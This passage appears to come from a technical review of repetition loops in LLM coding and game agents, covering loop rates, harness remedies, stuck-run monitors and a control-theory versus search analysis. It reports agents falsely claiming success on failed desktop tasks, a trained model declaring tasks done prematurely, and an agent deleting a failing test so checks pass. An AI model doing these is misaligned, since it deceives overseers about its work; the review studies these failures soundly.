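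Two more definitions come from studies of what to do about loops. *Stop Going in Circles* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) counts an action as repeated from the third time the agent takes it in the same situation. In the text games used for testing, the situation includes details such as the agent's location and what it is carrying. *TokenEconomizer* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares the first error line of each failed command or test, after removing numbers, memory addresses and file paths. A test that expects 10 and receives 12 therefore matches a later failure in which it receives 11, even if the agent is getting closer.

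| Study | What counts | Counted among | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Li and colleagues | edit, error, edit, error | failed runs | under 4% |
| 2024 SWE-agent paper | edit, error, edit, error | failed runs | 23.4% |
| Nanda and colleagues | repetition with little progress | all runs | 5.21% |
| *DeLoop*, Qwen3 8B with full history | one repeated call with the same result | all runs | 29.0% |
| Yu and colleagues, three games | same action in the same situation three times | all runs | 33%, 51% and 64% |
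| Li, Xu and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 | same error line twice | all runs | 75% |

These rates can't be compared directly. The last one is the highest, even though it belongs to one of the most capable agents in the table, because competent programmers also see the same error twice while working out a fix. Rates among failed runs exclude loops in successful runs. None of these counts covers OpenAI's GPT-6 models or Anthropic's Claude Fable models, so they don't show how often the strongest agents of late 2026 get stuck.

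### Repetition in successful runs

A harness that stops every run at the first repeat will also stop some runs that would have succeeded. Three of the studies report enough data to estimate how many. The table shows the share of runs that succeeded with and without a repeat, using each study's definition of a repeat.

| Agent and tasks | Success with a repeat | Success without a repeat |
|---|---|---|
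| Claude Opus 4.8, software issues | 36 of 45 (80%) | 14 of 15 (93%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, CodeGym | 52% | 88% |
| Qwen3 8B, CodeGym | 15% | 32% |
| Jev, household game | 14 of 44 (32%) | 90 of 90 (100%) |
| Jev, cooking game | 7 of 51 (14%) | 47 of 49 (96%) |
| Jev, navigation game | 3 of 64 (5%) | 36 of 36 (100%) |

Jev is a fast, cheap model that picks actions from a list without writing out any reasoning. In the navigation game, it almost always failed after repeating an action, so stopping at that point would have ended few runs that would have succeeded. When Claude Opus 4.8 worked on software issues, stopping at the first repeated error would have ended 36 of the 50 successful runs. Li, Xu and colleagues found that 51% of all spending came after the first repeated error, but more than half of that money went to runs that later succeeded.

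In every row, failure was more common after a repeat, but hard tasks probably cause both repeats and failure, and long runs give an agent more chances to repeat something.

### Refusing, hinting and switching models

The simplest response to a repeated action is to block it. *DeLoop* tested this with Qwen3 8B by returning the earlier result instead of running the call again. In 71.3% of tasks, the model still attempted a call it had already made, compared with 69.8% without the block, and its success rate barely changed (25.3% and 25.1%).

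A hint is more useful when the agent has finished the task but keeps going. *RADAgent* (2026), which describes an agent for processing genetic data, reports that the agent's model tended to repeat a tool call instead of ending the task. The harness then prompted the model to write a summary, which ended the loop in 12 of 14 cases, though all 14 came from only six sessions. An agent that has not yet found the bug needs a new idea, which a prompt to summarise can't supply.

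When an agent keeps repeating an action, a stronger model might find a way out of the loop. In Yu and colleagues' system, a smaller model, Jev, chooses the actions until it proposes the same one for the third time in the same situation. The harness then discards the proposal and lets a large language model choose up to two actions before Jev takes over again. In one household game, the task was to cool a tomato and put it in the microwave. Jev put the tomato in without cooling it, then kept opening, closing and examining the microwave. The larger model took the tomato out, and Jev completed the task seven steps after the handover. When Jev ran alone, it reached the 100-step limit.

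Averaged over seven larger models, this help raised Jev's success rate by 21 percentage points in the household game, 60 in the navigation game and 30 in the cooking game. It also cost an average of 71%, 31% and 46% less, respectively, than using the larger model throughout. With GPT-6 Astra, both approaches solved every household task, but the cost per task fell from 46 cents to about 5.

Avoiding the repetition accounts for only part of the gain. Replacing the repeated action with Jev's next choice raised success in the navigation game from 39% to 62%, while help from the larger models raised it to an average of 99%. Timing seems to matter too. In a separate comparison, the harness called a larger model at random moments, for about the same total number of actions, and success in that game was 74% instead of 99%. But each random call lasted only one action, so the length of the help may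 also explain the difference.

Waiting longer before asking for help did not save money. In a test on 60 other tasks, handing over at the fourth attempt instead of the third lowered successes from 53 to 47 and increased calls to the larger model. Handing over at the second attempt also gave 53 successes, but with about a fifth more calls than at the third.

In the cooking game, GPT-6 Astra solved all 100 games alone but only 83 with Jev. In all 17 failures, Jev had taken an irreversible action that lost the game, so help triggered by a loop couldn't save it. These games also have a fixed list of allowed actions, whereas a coding agent can write any edit, so it will return to exactly the same situation much less often.

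### Stopping unproductive runs

*TokenEconomizer* tests a more cautious method on coding agents. The method records how many turns the agent needed for earlier successful tasks in the same project, takes the 90th percentile and adds 25%. If a run exceeds that length, repeats an error or produces many errors close together, a language model reviews a summary of the agent's recent actions, which includes commands, edited file names and error lines but not the task. If the model classifies the agent as stuck with high confidence, the harness asks the agent to try something different. If the pattern returns and the model again classifies the agent as stuck, the harness ends the run. The harness can also end a run without this classification once it reaches 2.5 times the expected length, but only if the agent is also editing heavily, producing many errors and repeating the same ones.

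In one run, Claude Opus 4.8 edited the same file 11 times without running a test. After the system redirected it, it looked up the existing tests, ran them and finished in 31 turns. In a run without the system, it took 42 turns to finish the same task, although two single runs could differ that much by chance.

The researchers tested this guard separately from the system's other cost-saving measures on 277 software issues, running each three times. It reduced costs by 7.1% with Claude Sonnet 5 and 5.4% with Claude Opus 4.8, including the cost of the reviews. The success rate rose from 74.7% to 76.2% with Sonnet and fell from 74.0% to 72.6% with Opus. The guard redirected roughly one run in ten and ended only 3% to 4%. Some of the runs it ended would have failed anyway. In one example, the agent without the guard also failed, seven turns later. Wrongly stopped runs must therefore be rare,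 but the results don't show how many there were.

Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026), in *CURA*, set a limit on false alarms in advance. Their agent operated a desktop computer, and 64 of its 71 failed runs ended with a claim of success. In one, the agent wrote "Wait, I've been going in circles" and later declared the task done. Their monitor therefore ignores the agent's claims about the outcome and scores each step on six signals, including unfamiliar screens, unusually long outputs and phrases such as "different approach". It adds the scores up as follows:

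new total = max(0, old total + score − 0.5)

CUSUM, a standard method in industrial quality control, keeps a running total in which a single odd step soon fades, but a series of them builds up until it sets off an alarm. The researchers used successful runs to set the alarm level so that, with 95% confidence, no more than 10% of such runs would set it off.

The alarm caught 42.3% of the failures, typically 31 steps before the run ended, and went off in 6.6% of successful runs. At those rates, the 71 failures and 290 successes would produce about 49 alarms, 19 of them false. Because most runs succeed, even a low false-alarm rate can make a large share of the alarms false. An alarm is therefore a better reason to ask for help than to stop the run. When the harness responded by calling a stronger model, fully completed tasks rose from 290 to 305.

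Measuring only how much text the agent had produced worked nearly as well. With the same 10% limit on false alarms, this measure caught 34% of failures, compared with 41% for the full monitor in that comparison. A harness that already tracks token use can therefore get much of the benefit without detecting repetition.

### Training models to avoid loops

Another option is to train the model to avoid loops. *DeLoop* collected cases in which an agent had repeated a call and later done something else, then trained the model to prefer the later action. This needed no human labels and no information about whether the run had succeeded. With summarised history, the training cut Qwen3 8B's loop rate on CodeGym from 57.3% to 6.1% and its average run from 15 steps to fewer than 5, but its success rate rose only from 25.1% to 25.9%. The larger Qwen3 32B's success rate rose more, from 37.7% to 44.8%.

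The smaller model had partly learned to finish early. At points where the original model had looped, the trained model declared the task done 24.0% of the time, up from 3.6% before training. It chose the action that had originally broken the loop 19.2% of the time, down slightly from 20.8%.

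## How far control theory explains these failures

Control theory offers a single explanation for many of these loops: the agent fails to settle for the same reasons as a badly tuned heating system. That explanation depends on five premises:

1. The loop feeds results back to the agent.
2. The error has a measurable size and direction.
3. The agent's response to an error is regular enough to have a gain.
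4. Oscillations in real loops change with gain and delay as the theory predicts.
5. Remedies borrowed from control theory work for the reasons that the theory gives.

### Feedback and what it controls

The first premise is hard to dispute. Zhang and colleagues describe an agent's run as a closed loop in which the harness combines the current state, the agent's action and the result into the next state. The model alone is open-loop because it can correct itself only through feedback from the harness.

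But this premise is true of so many systems that it explains little. Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues (2026), in *When control meets large language models*, describe even the training of models on human preferences as a control loop. Researchers also disagree about what an agent loop controls. *Context Assembly as the Controlled Variable* (2026) compares its approach with five others from the same year, and each of the six controls a different thing, such as the choice of tool, the harness's code or the contents of the prompt.

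This disagreement doesn't refute the analogy, because engineers can also divide one machine into controller and plant in several ways. But a gain is a ratio between two particular quantities, so nobody can calculate it before choosing them.

### Measuring the error with embeddings

The second premise is the weakest for code, because a failing test rarely shows how far the program is from a correct one. One could measure that distance with embeddings, lists of numbers that a model calculates so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

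In *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, Tacheny (2025) used this method to follow two loops for 50 revisions each. Both started from the sentence "Music has the power to connect people across cultures and generations." In one loop, Tacheny prompted a small DeepSeek model to make the sentence slightly more natural without changing its meaning. In the other, the model had to summarise the sentence and then negate its main idea. Tacheny adjusted the similarity scores, which have a maximum of 1, to match human ratings.

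| | Paraphrasing | Negation |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to previous version | 0.82 to 0.95 | mostly 0.2 to 0.6 |
| Similarity to original | settled near 0.75 | mostly below 0.2 |
| Stable groups of similar versions | 1 to 5, depending on how strictly Tacheny defined a group | none |

Tacheny concludes that the paraphrasing loop converges, that the negation loop does not, and that the prompt causes the difference. The evidence is one model, one starting sentence and one printed run of each loop.

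Tacheny also reports no oscillation, but the printed paraphrases contain one. From revision 3 to revision 13, every odd-numbered version uses the phrase "bridge cultural divides" and every even-numbered version uses "transcend cultural boundaries". Wang and colleagues detected such two-step cycles by comparing each version with the one two revisions earlier, which Tacheny did not do. The two phrases mean nearly the same thing, so the alternating versions have similar embeddings and the loop appears to converge.

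The meaning also changed, although the prompt told the model to preserve it exactly. By revision 50, "generations" had become "time zones". A similarity of 0.75 is still above the study's 0.65 threshold for high similarity.

### Distance and correctness

An embedding would be even less useful for repair if it placed correct and faulty programs equally close to the target. Kapoor and Khan (2026) tested this in *ExecRetrieval* with 939 Python tasks. Each task had a written description and a correct program, and all but one had four faulty versions that each differed from the correct program by a single edit. Embedding models ranked the programs by similarity to the description.

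The best model ranked the correct program first in 33.1% of tasks, compared with 20% for a random choice among the five versions. At least one faulty version scored higher than the correct program in 66.8% of tasks with Google's Gemini Embedding 2. With Qwen3-Embedding-8B, this happened in 78.4% of tasks, which is barely better than the 80% expected by chance. These embeddings can find programs on the right topic but are poor at detecting the small faults that often remain late in a repair.

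Embeddings do better when programs differ by more than one edit. In *EmbeddedKittens*, Fein and Fraser (2026) compared student programs in Scratch, a visual block language, with a model solution to each exercise. With the best embedding for each of three exercises, distance from the solution explained 45%, 49% and 13% of the variation in the share of tests passed. The third exercise allowed several designs, so a nearly correct program could be far from the model solution. In another exercise, a related measure of progress explained 44% to 74% of the variation across 1,088 snapshots of students' work. But all these measurements require a known solution, which an agent fixing a bug does not have.

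Comparing what programs do is a more promising approach. *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* (2026) defines the similarity of two programs by their behaviour on tests, so programs with different code count as equivalent if they behave identically on those tests. *DIFUZZI* (2026) describes a tool that estimates similarity by running two programs on many generated inputs and looks for inputs on which they differ. This again requires a reference program, which an agent has when it translates or speeds up existing code.

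Even then, the score shows the size of the error but not its direction. Suppose the reference for `clean` is `line.rstrip()`, and the inputs are ten lines, of which three have only leading spaces, three have only trailing spaces and four have neither. Both `line` and `line.strip()` match the reference on seven lines, but `line` strips too little and `line.strip()` strips too much. To find the direction, the agent has to examine a line where its output differs from the reference output.

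### Whether the agent's response has a gain

The best evidence for the third premise comes from word counts. Jiang and colleagues estimated each model's response curve from 24 texts and then measured it again on 48 others. The two curves had a rank correlation above 0.85 for all ten model versions, so a model's response to a fresh draft is fairly regular. In full runs, each model's own curve predicted its edits somewhat better than a single curve shared by all the models, though the average error was large.

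The gain and delay formulas assume a linear, time-invariant system, in which doubling the error doubles the correction, and the same error always produces the same correction. Models violate both assumptions, because some respond differently to requests for longer and shorter texts, and their responses can change as the history grows. *RAudit* (2026) applies a PID controller to models' reasoning. A PID controller bases its correction on the current error, the sum of past errors and the error's rate of change. *RAudit* calls this an approximation, because language model agents are not linear, time-invariant systems.

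Engineers often control irregular systems by treating the irregular part as a disturbance of limited size. Du and Chan suggest treating the plausible but wrong outputs of language models in physical systems this way. But their guarantees come from the conventional controller beneath the model. In a repair loop, one wrong character can make every test fail, so there is no useful limit on the harm from a small mistake.

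Control theory can prove a system stable even when its response is irregular, by finding a quantity that falls as the system runs, called a Lyapunov function. The count of failing tests plays much the same role when a harness accepts only edits that lower it, however erratic the agent's proposals are. *Context Assembly as the Controlled Variable* offers no comparable proof of stability for its own method, because the model it controls is stochastic.

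### Whether gain and delay cause real oscillations

The fourth premise has good support where errors are numerical, as in neural network training. Itkin found that delay also increased fluctuations among language models, but in that study the harness calculated each correction, and the measurements do not establish lasting oscillation or a limit cycle.

Researchers have mostly observed oscillation in code without varying the gain or delay. According to *Mutation Without Variation* (2026), Peitek and colleagues had models repeatedly refactor code for readability, and with some prompts the code alternated between a few variants. Explaining this by saying that those prompts raised the gain would be circular if the oscillation were the only evidence of a higher gain.

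The delay equation predicts that longer delays produce longer swings. Researchers could test this by giving agents outdated test reports labelled as current and measuring whether the cycles lengthen with the delay. Gao and colleagues' experiments with outdated reports were too short to show this effect.

Wang-Lin and colleagues found more and longer cycles with search-and-replace edits than with whole-file rewrites, which seems to directly contradict the theory that smaller corrections should make a loop more stable. The likely explanation is that the size of an edit is not its gain. Changing `l - k` to `l - k + 1` adds only a few characters, but it can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Their loop also had no test results, so there was no measured error with which to calculate the gain.

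This defence protects the theory but weakens the practical advice people might draw from it. An instruction to make smaller edits doesn't necessarily lower the gain, and nobody can check whether it has without a better measure of error.

### CyberCorrect: a remedy designed as a control system

If control theory explains these failures, remedies based on it should work for the reasons it predicts. *CyberCorrect* (Wu, Liu and Shu, 2026) describes a system that uses a sensor, a controller and a "convergence judge" to correct answers to reasoning questions. In one example, a shop takes 20% off a price and then another 15% off the reduced price. The model adds the two discounts and answers 35%.

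The sensor makes three checks. The model solves the problem five times, and only three answers agree. It rates its confidence in the second step at 35 out of 100. It also examines whether each step follows from the one before, and finds one that doesn't. A weighted sum turns these results into a severity score:

0.4 × 0.4 + 0.35 × 0.65 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.64

The sensor classifies the fault as an arithmetic error in step 2. The controller then selects a prompt for that type of error, with the instruction that the second discount applies to the reduced price, and the model gives the correct answer, 32%. The closest thing in the system to a gain is the controller's rule of requesting a minimal edit if the severity is 0.7 or less, and a new solution from the faulty step onwards if it is higher.

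The convergence judge stops the loop after three revisions, or sooner if the severity changes by less than 0.05 or the answer returns to the one from two revisions earlier. If the severity rises by more than 0.1, the judge restores the previous version.

Wu and colleagues call such a rise overshoot, though in control theory the word means passing the target, not just getting worse. Their overshoot rate is the share of tasks with at least one such rise, and their oscillation rate is the share in which the answer changes and then changes back. The table shows results for GPT-4 on 440 tasks, most with a planted error. Chain-of-Verification, the best of the earlier methods, breaks an answer into smaller questions that the model can check.

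| System | Accuracy | Overshoot | Oscillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 58.4% | | |
| Prompt to reconsider | 61.2% | 22.7% | 14.5% |
| Chain-of-Verification | 73.6% | 13.9% | 8.4% |
| CyberCorrect | 79.8% | 8.2% | 3.6% |
| CyberCorrect without sensor | 72.4% | 19.3% | 12.1% |
| CyberCorrect without prompts for each error type | 74.2% | 14.8% | 8.7% |
| CyberCorrect without convergence judge | 76.7% | 17.5% | 10.3% |
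| CyberCorrect without restoring versions | 77.1% | 15.6% | 4.2% |

Removing the convergence judge more than doubled overshoot and almost tripled oscillation. Part of this effect is automatic, because a loop that stops sooner has fewer chances to do either. Accuracy fell most when the sensor or the specific prompts were removed, but telling a model what is wrong should help under almost any theory. A single revision, which is too few for oscillation, raised accuracy to 73.4%, 15 points above no correction. The full system gained 21.4 points.

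The smaller differences are also uncertain. With 440 tasks, each accuracy has a margin of error of almost four points, although comparing the versions task by task could be more precise. A version that used only the agreement check and at most two revisions scored 77.9%. The full system with only the confidence ratings removed scored 76.3%.

None of these comparisons varies the strength of the correction while keeping the sensor the same, so they can't show whether oscillation depends on gain. Restoring a better version and stopping at a repeated answer are also common in methods that have nothing to do with control. Wu and colleagues describe control theory as a "design vocabulary" and don't prove stability.

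Their published algorithm can even use stale evidence. When the judge restores the previous answer, it also restores that answer's severity score, but keeps the type and location of the error found in the rejected answer. The next prompt can therefore include an instruction to fix an error that the restored answer doesn't contain.

*PID-Gated Continual Prompt Adaptation Under Noisy Feedback* (2026) uses PID-style rules from control theory to decide when a model should rewrite a prompt. A harness can control the timing of edits more easily than their size, but the rules still need an error expressed as a number.

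### Repair as a search

A rival account treats repair as optimisation, in which the agent chooses among separate options instead of steering a quantity towards a target. *Make Every Expansion Count* (2026) describes repair as a tree with the faulty program at its root. A model reads the test output and proposes several edits, and a search policy picks one to try. Each edit produces a new program, for which the model proposes more edits. Untried edits to earlier programs remain available, whereas a simple repair loop continues only from the latest version.

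This account is easier to test. The researchers first tried every proposed edit down to a fixed depth, then compared policies on the same trees of edits. Any difference in results must come from the order in which the policies chose edits.

Searches can cycle without any gain or delay. A classic example is the simplex method for linear programming, which maximises a formula subject to limits. The limits enclose a flat-sided shape, and the method moves from corner to corner, normally raising the formula's value. It keeps a list of variables that may be above zero and swaps one of them at each step. If more limits than necessary meet at a corner, several lists correspond to that corner. The method can then keep swapping variables without moving, until it returns to a list it has already used.

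Suppose we want to maximise 10x1 − 57x2 − 9x3 − 24x4, where no variable may be negative and

```
0.5·x1 − 5.5·x2 − 2.5·x3 + 9·x4 ≤ 0
0.5·x1 − 1.5·x2 − 0.5·x3 +   x4 ≤ 0
    x1                          ≤ 1
```

Three more variables, x5 to x7, measure the room left under each limit and form the first list. One natural rule adds the variable that raises the value fastest. Bland's rule instead adds the lowest-numbered variable that would raise it. If several variables could leave the list, both rules here remove the lowest-numbered one.

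| Step | Fastest rise | Bland's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | add x1, remove x5 | same |
| 2 | add x2, remove x6 | same |
| 3 | add x3, remove x1 | same |
| 4 | add x4, remove x2 | same |
| 5 | add x5, remove x3 | same |
| 6 | add x6, remove x4 (first list again) | add x1, remove x4 |
| 7 | add x1, remove x5, and so on forever | add x3, remove x7 (maximum reached) |

The value stays at zero for the first six steps under both rules. Bland's rule then reaches the maximum of 1, and it prevents such cycles in every linear program. The agent that alternates between `line` and `line.strip()` is in a similar position, because its edits change the code but leave one test failing. Bland's rule doesn't transfer directly to the agent, though, because it depends on the structure of linear programs. Ruff also applied the corrections from its two conflicting rules in a fixed way, and it still looped.

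Tabu search has a cure that fits code better. It is a form of local search, which repeatedly moves from one candidate to a similar one. Tabu search forbids recent moves or candidates for a while and takes the best remaining option, even if that is temporarily worse. Suppose the harness forbids the last two versions of `clean` and asks the model for a second choice when the first is on the list:

```
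start             return line            test_padding FAILED
1  first choice   return line.strip()    test_indent FAILED
2  first choice   return line            forbidden
   second choice  return line.rstrip()   both tests passed
```

A short list can still allow a longer cycle, as it did in the paraphrasing experiments. A ban also helps only if the model has a good second choice. Banning exact copies would not stop the run of similar edits that Jaiswal and colleagues observed.

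Another option is to restart from a fresh candidate. In *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (2026), repeated rewriting raised the share of valid outputs from 45% to 87% in two rounds. The researchers then deliberately introduced a mismatch into the prompt, and by the sixth round the share had fallen to 12%. With independent attempts, the share stayed between 47% and 85%. Independent attempts don't carry over damage from earlier rounds, although the mismatch probably accounts for much of the drop to 12%.

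### Which failures fit which account

Control theory is more useful when feedback gives the size of an error as a number, or when it is late or noisy. It explains why an agent can overshoot a word count, change good code after a flaky test fails, or undo a fix because of an outdated report. Ordinary search methods help less with these failures because they usually assume that each candidate has an accurate, current score.

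The search account better fits an agent that alternates between two faulty programs or keeps proposing the same useless edit. It also makes the result about small edits less surprising, since an agent limited to nearby programs may need more steps and has more chances to return to an old one. Contradictory linter settings fit it too, because they create what is called an infeasible problem in optimisation, where no option satisfies every constraint. The remedy is to change the constraints rather than search longer.

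Neither account does much to explain false convergence. When an agent deletes a failing test, the measured error falls to zero and the search finds an option that passes every remaining check, but the program is still broken.
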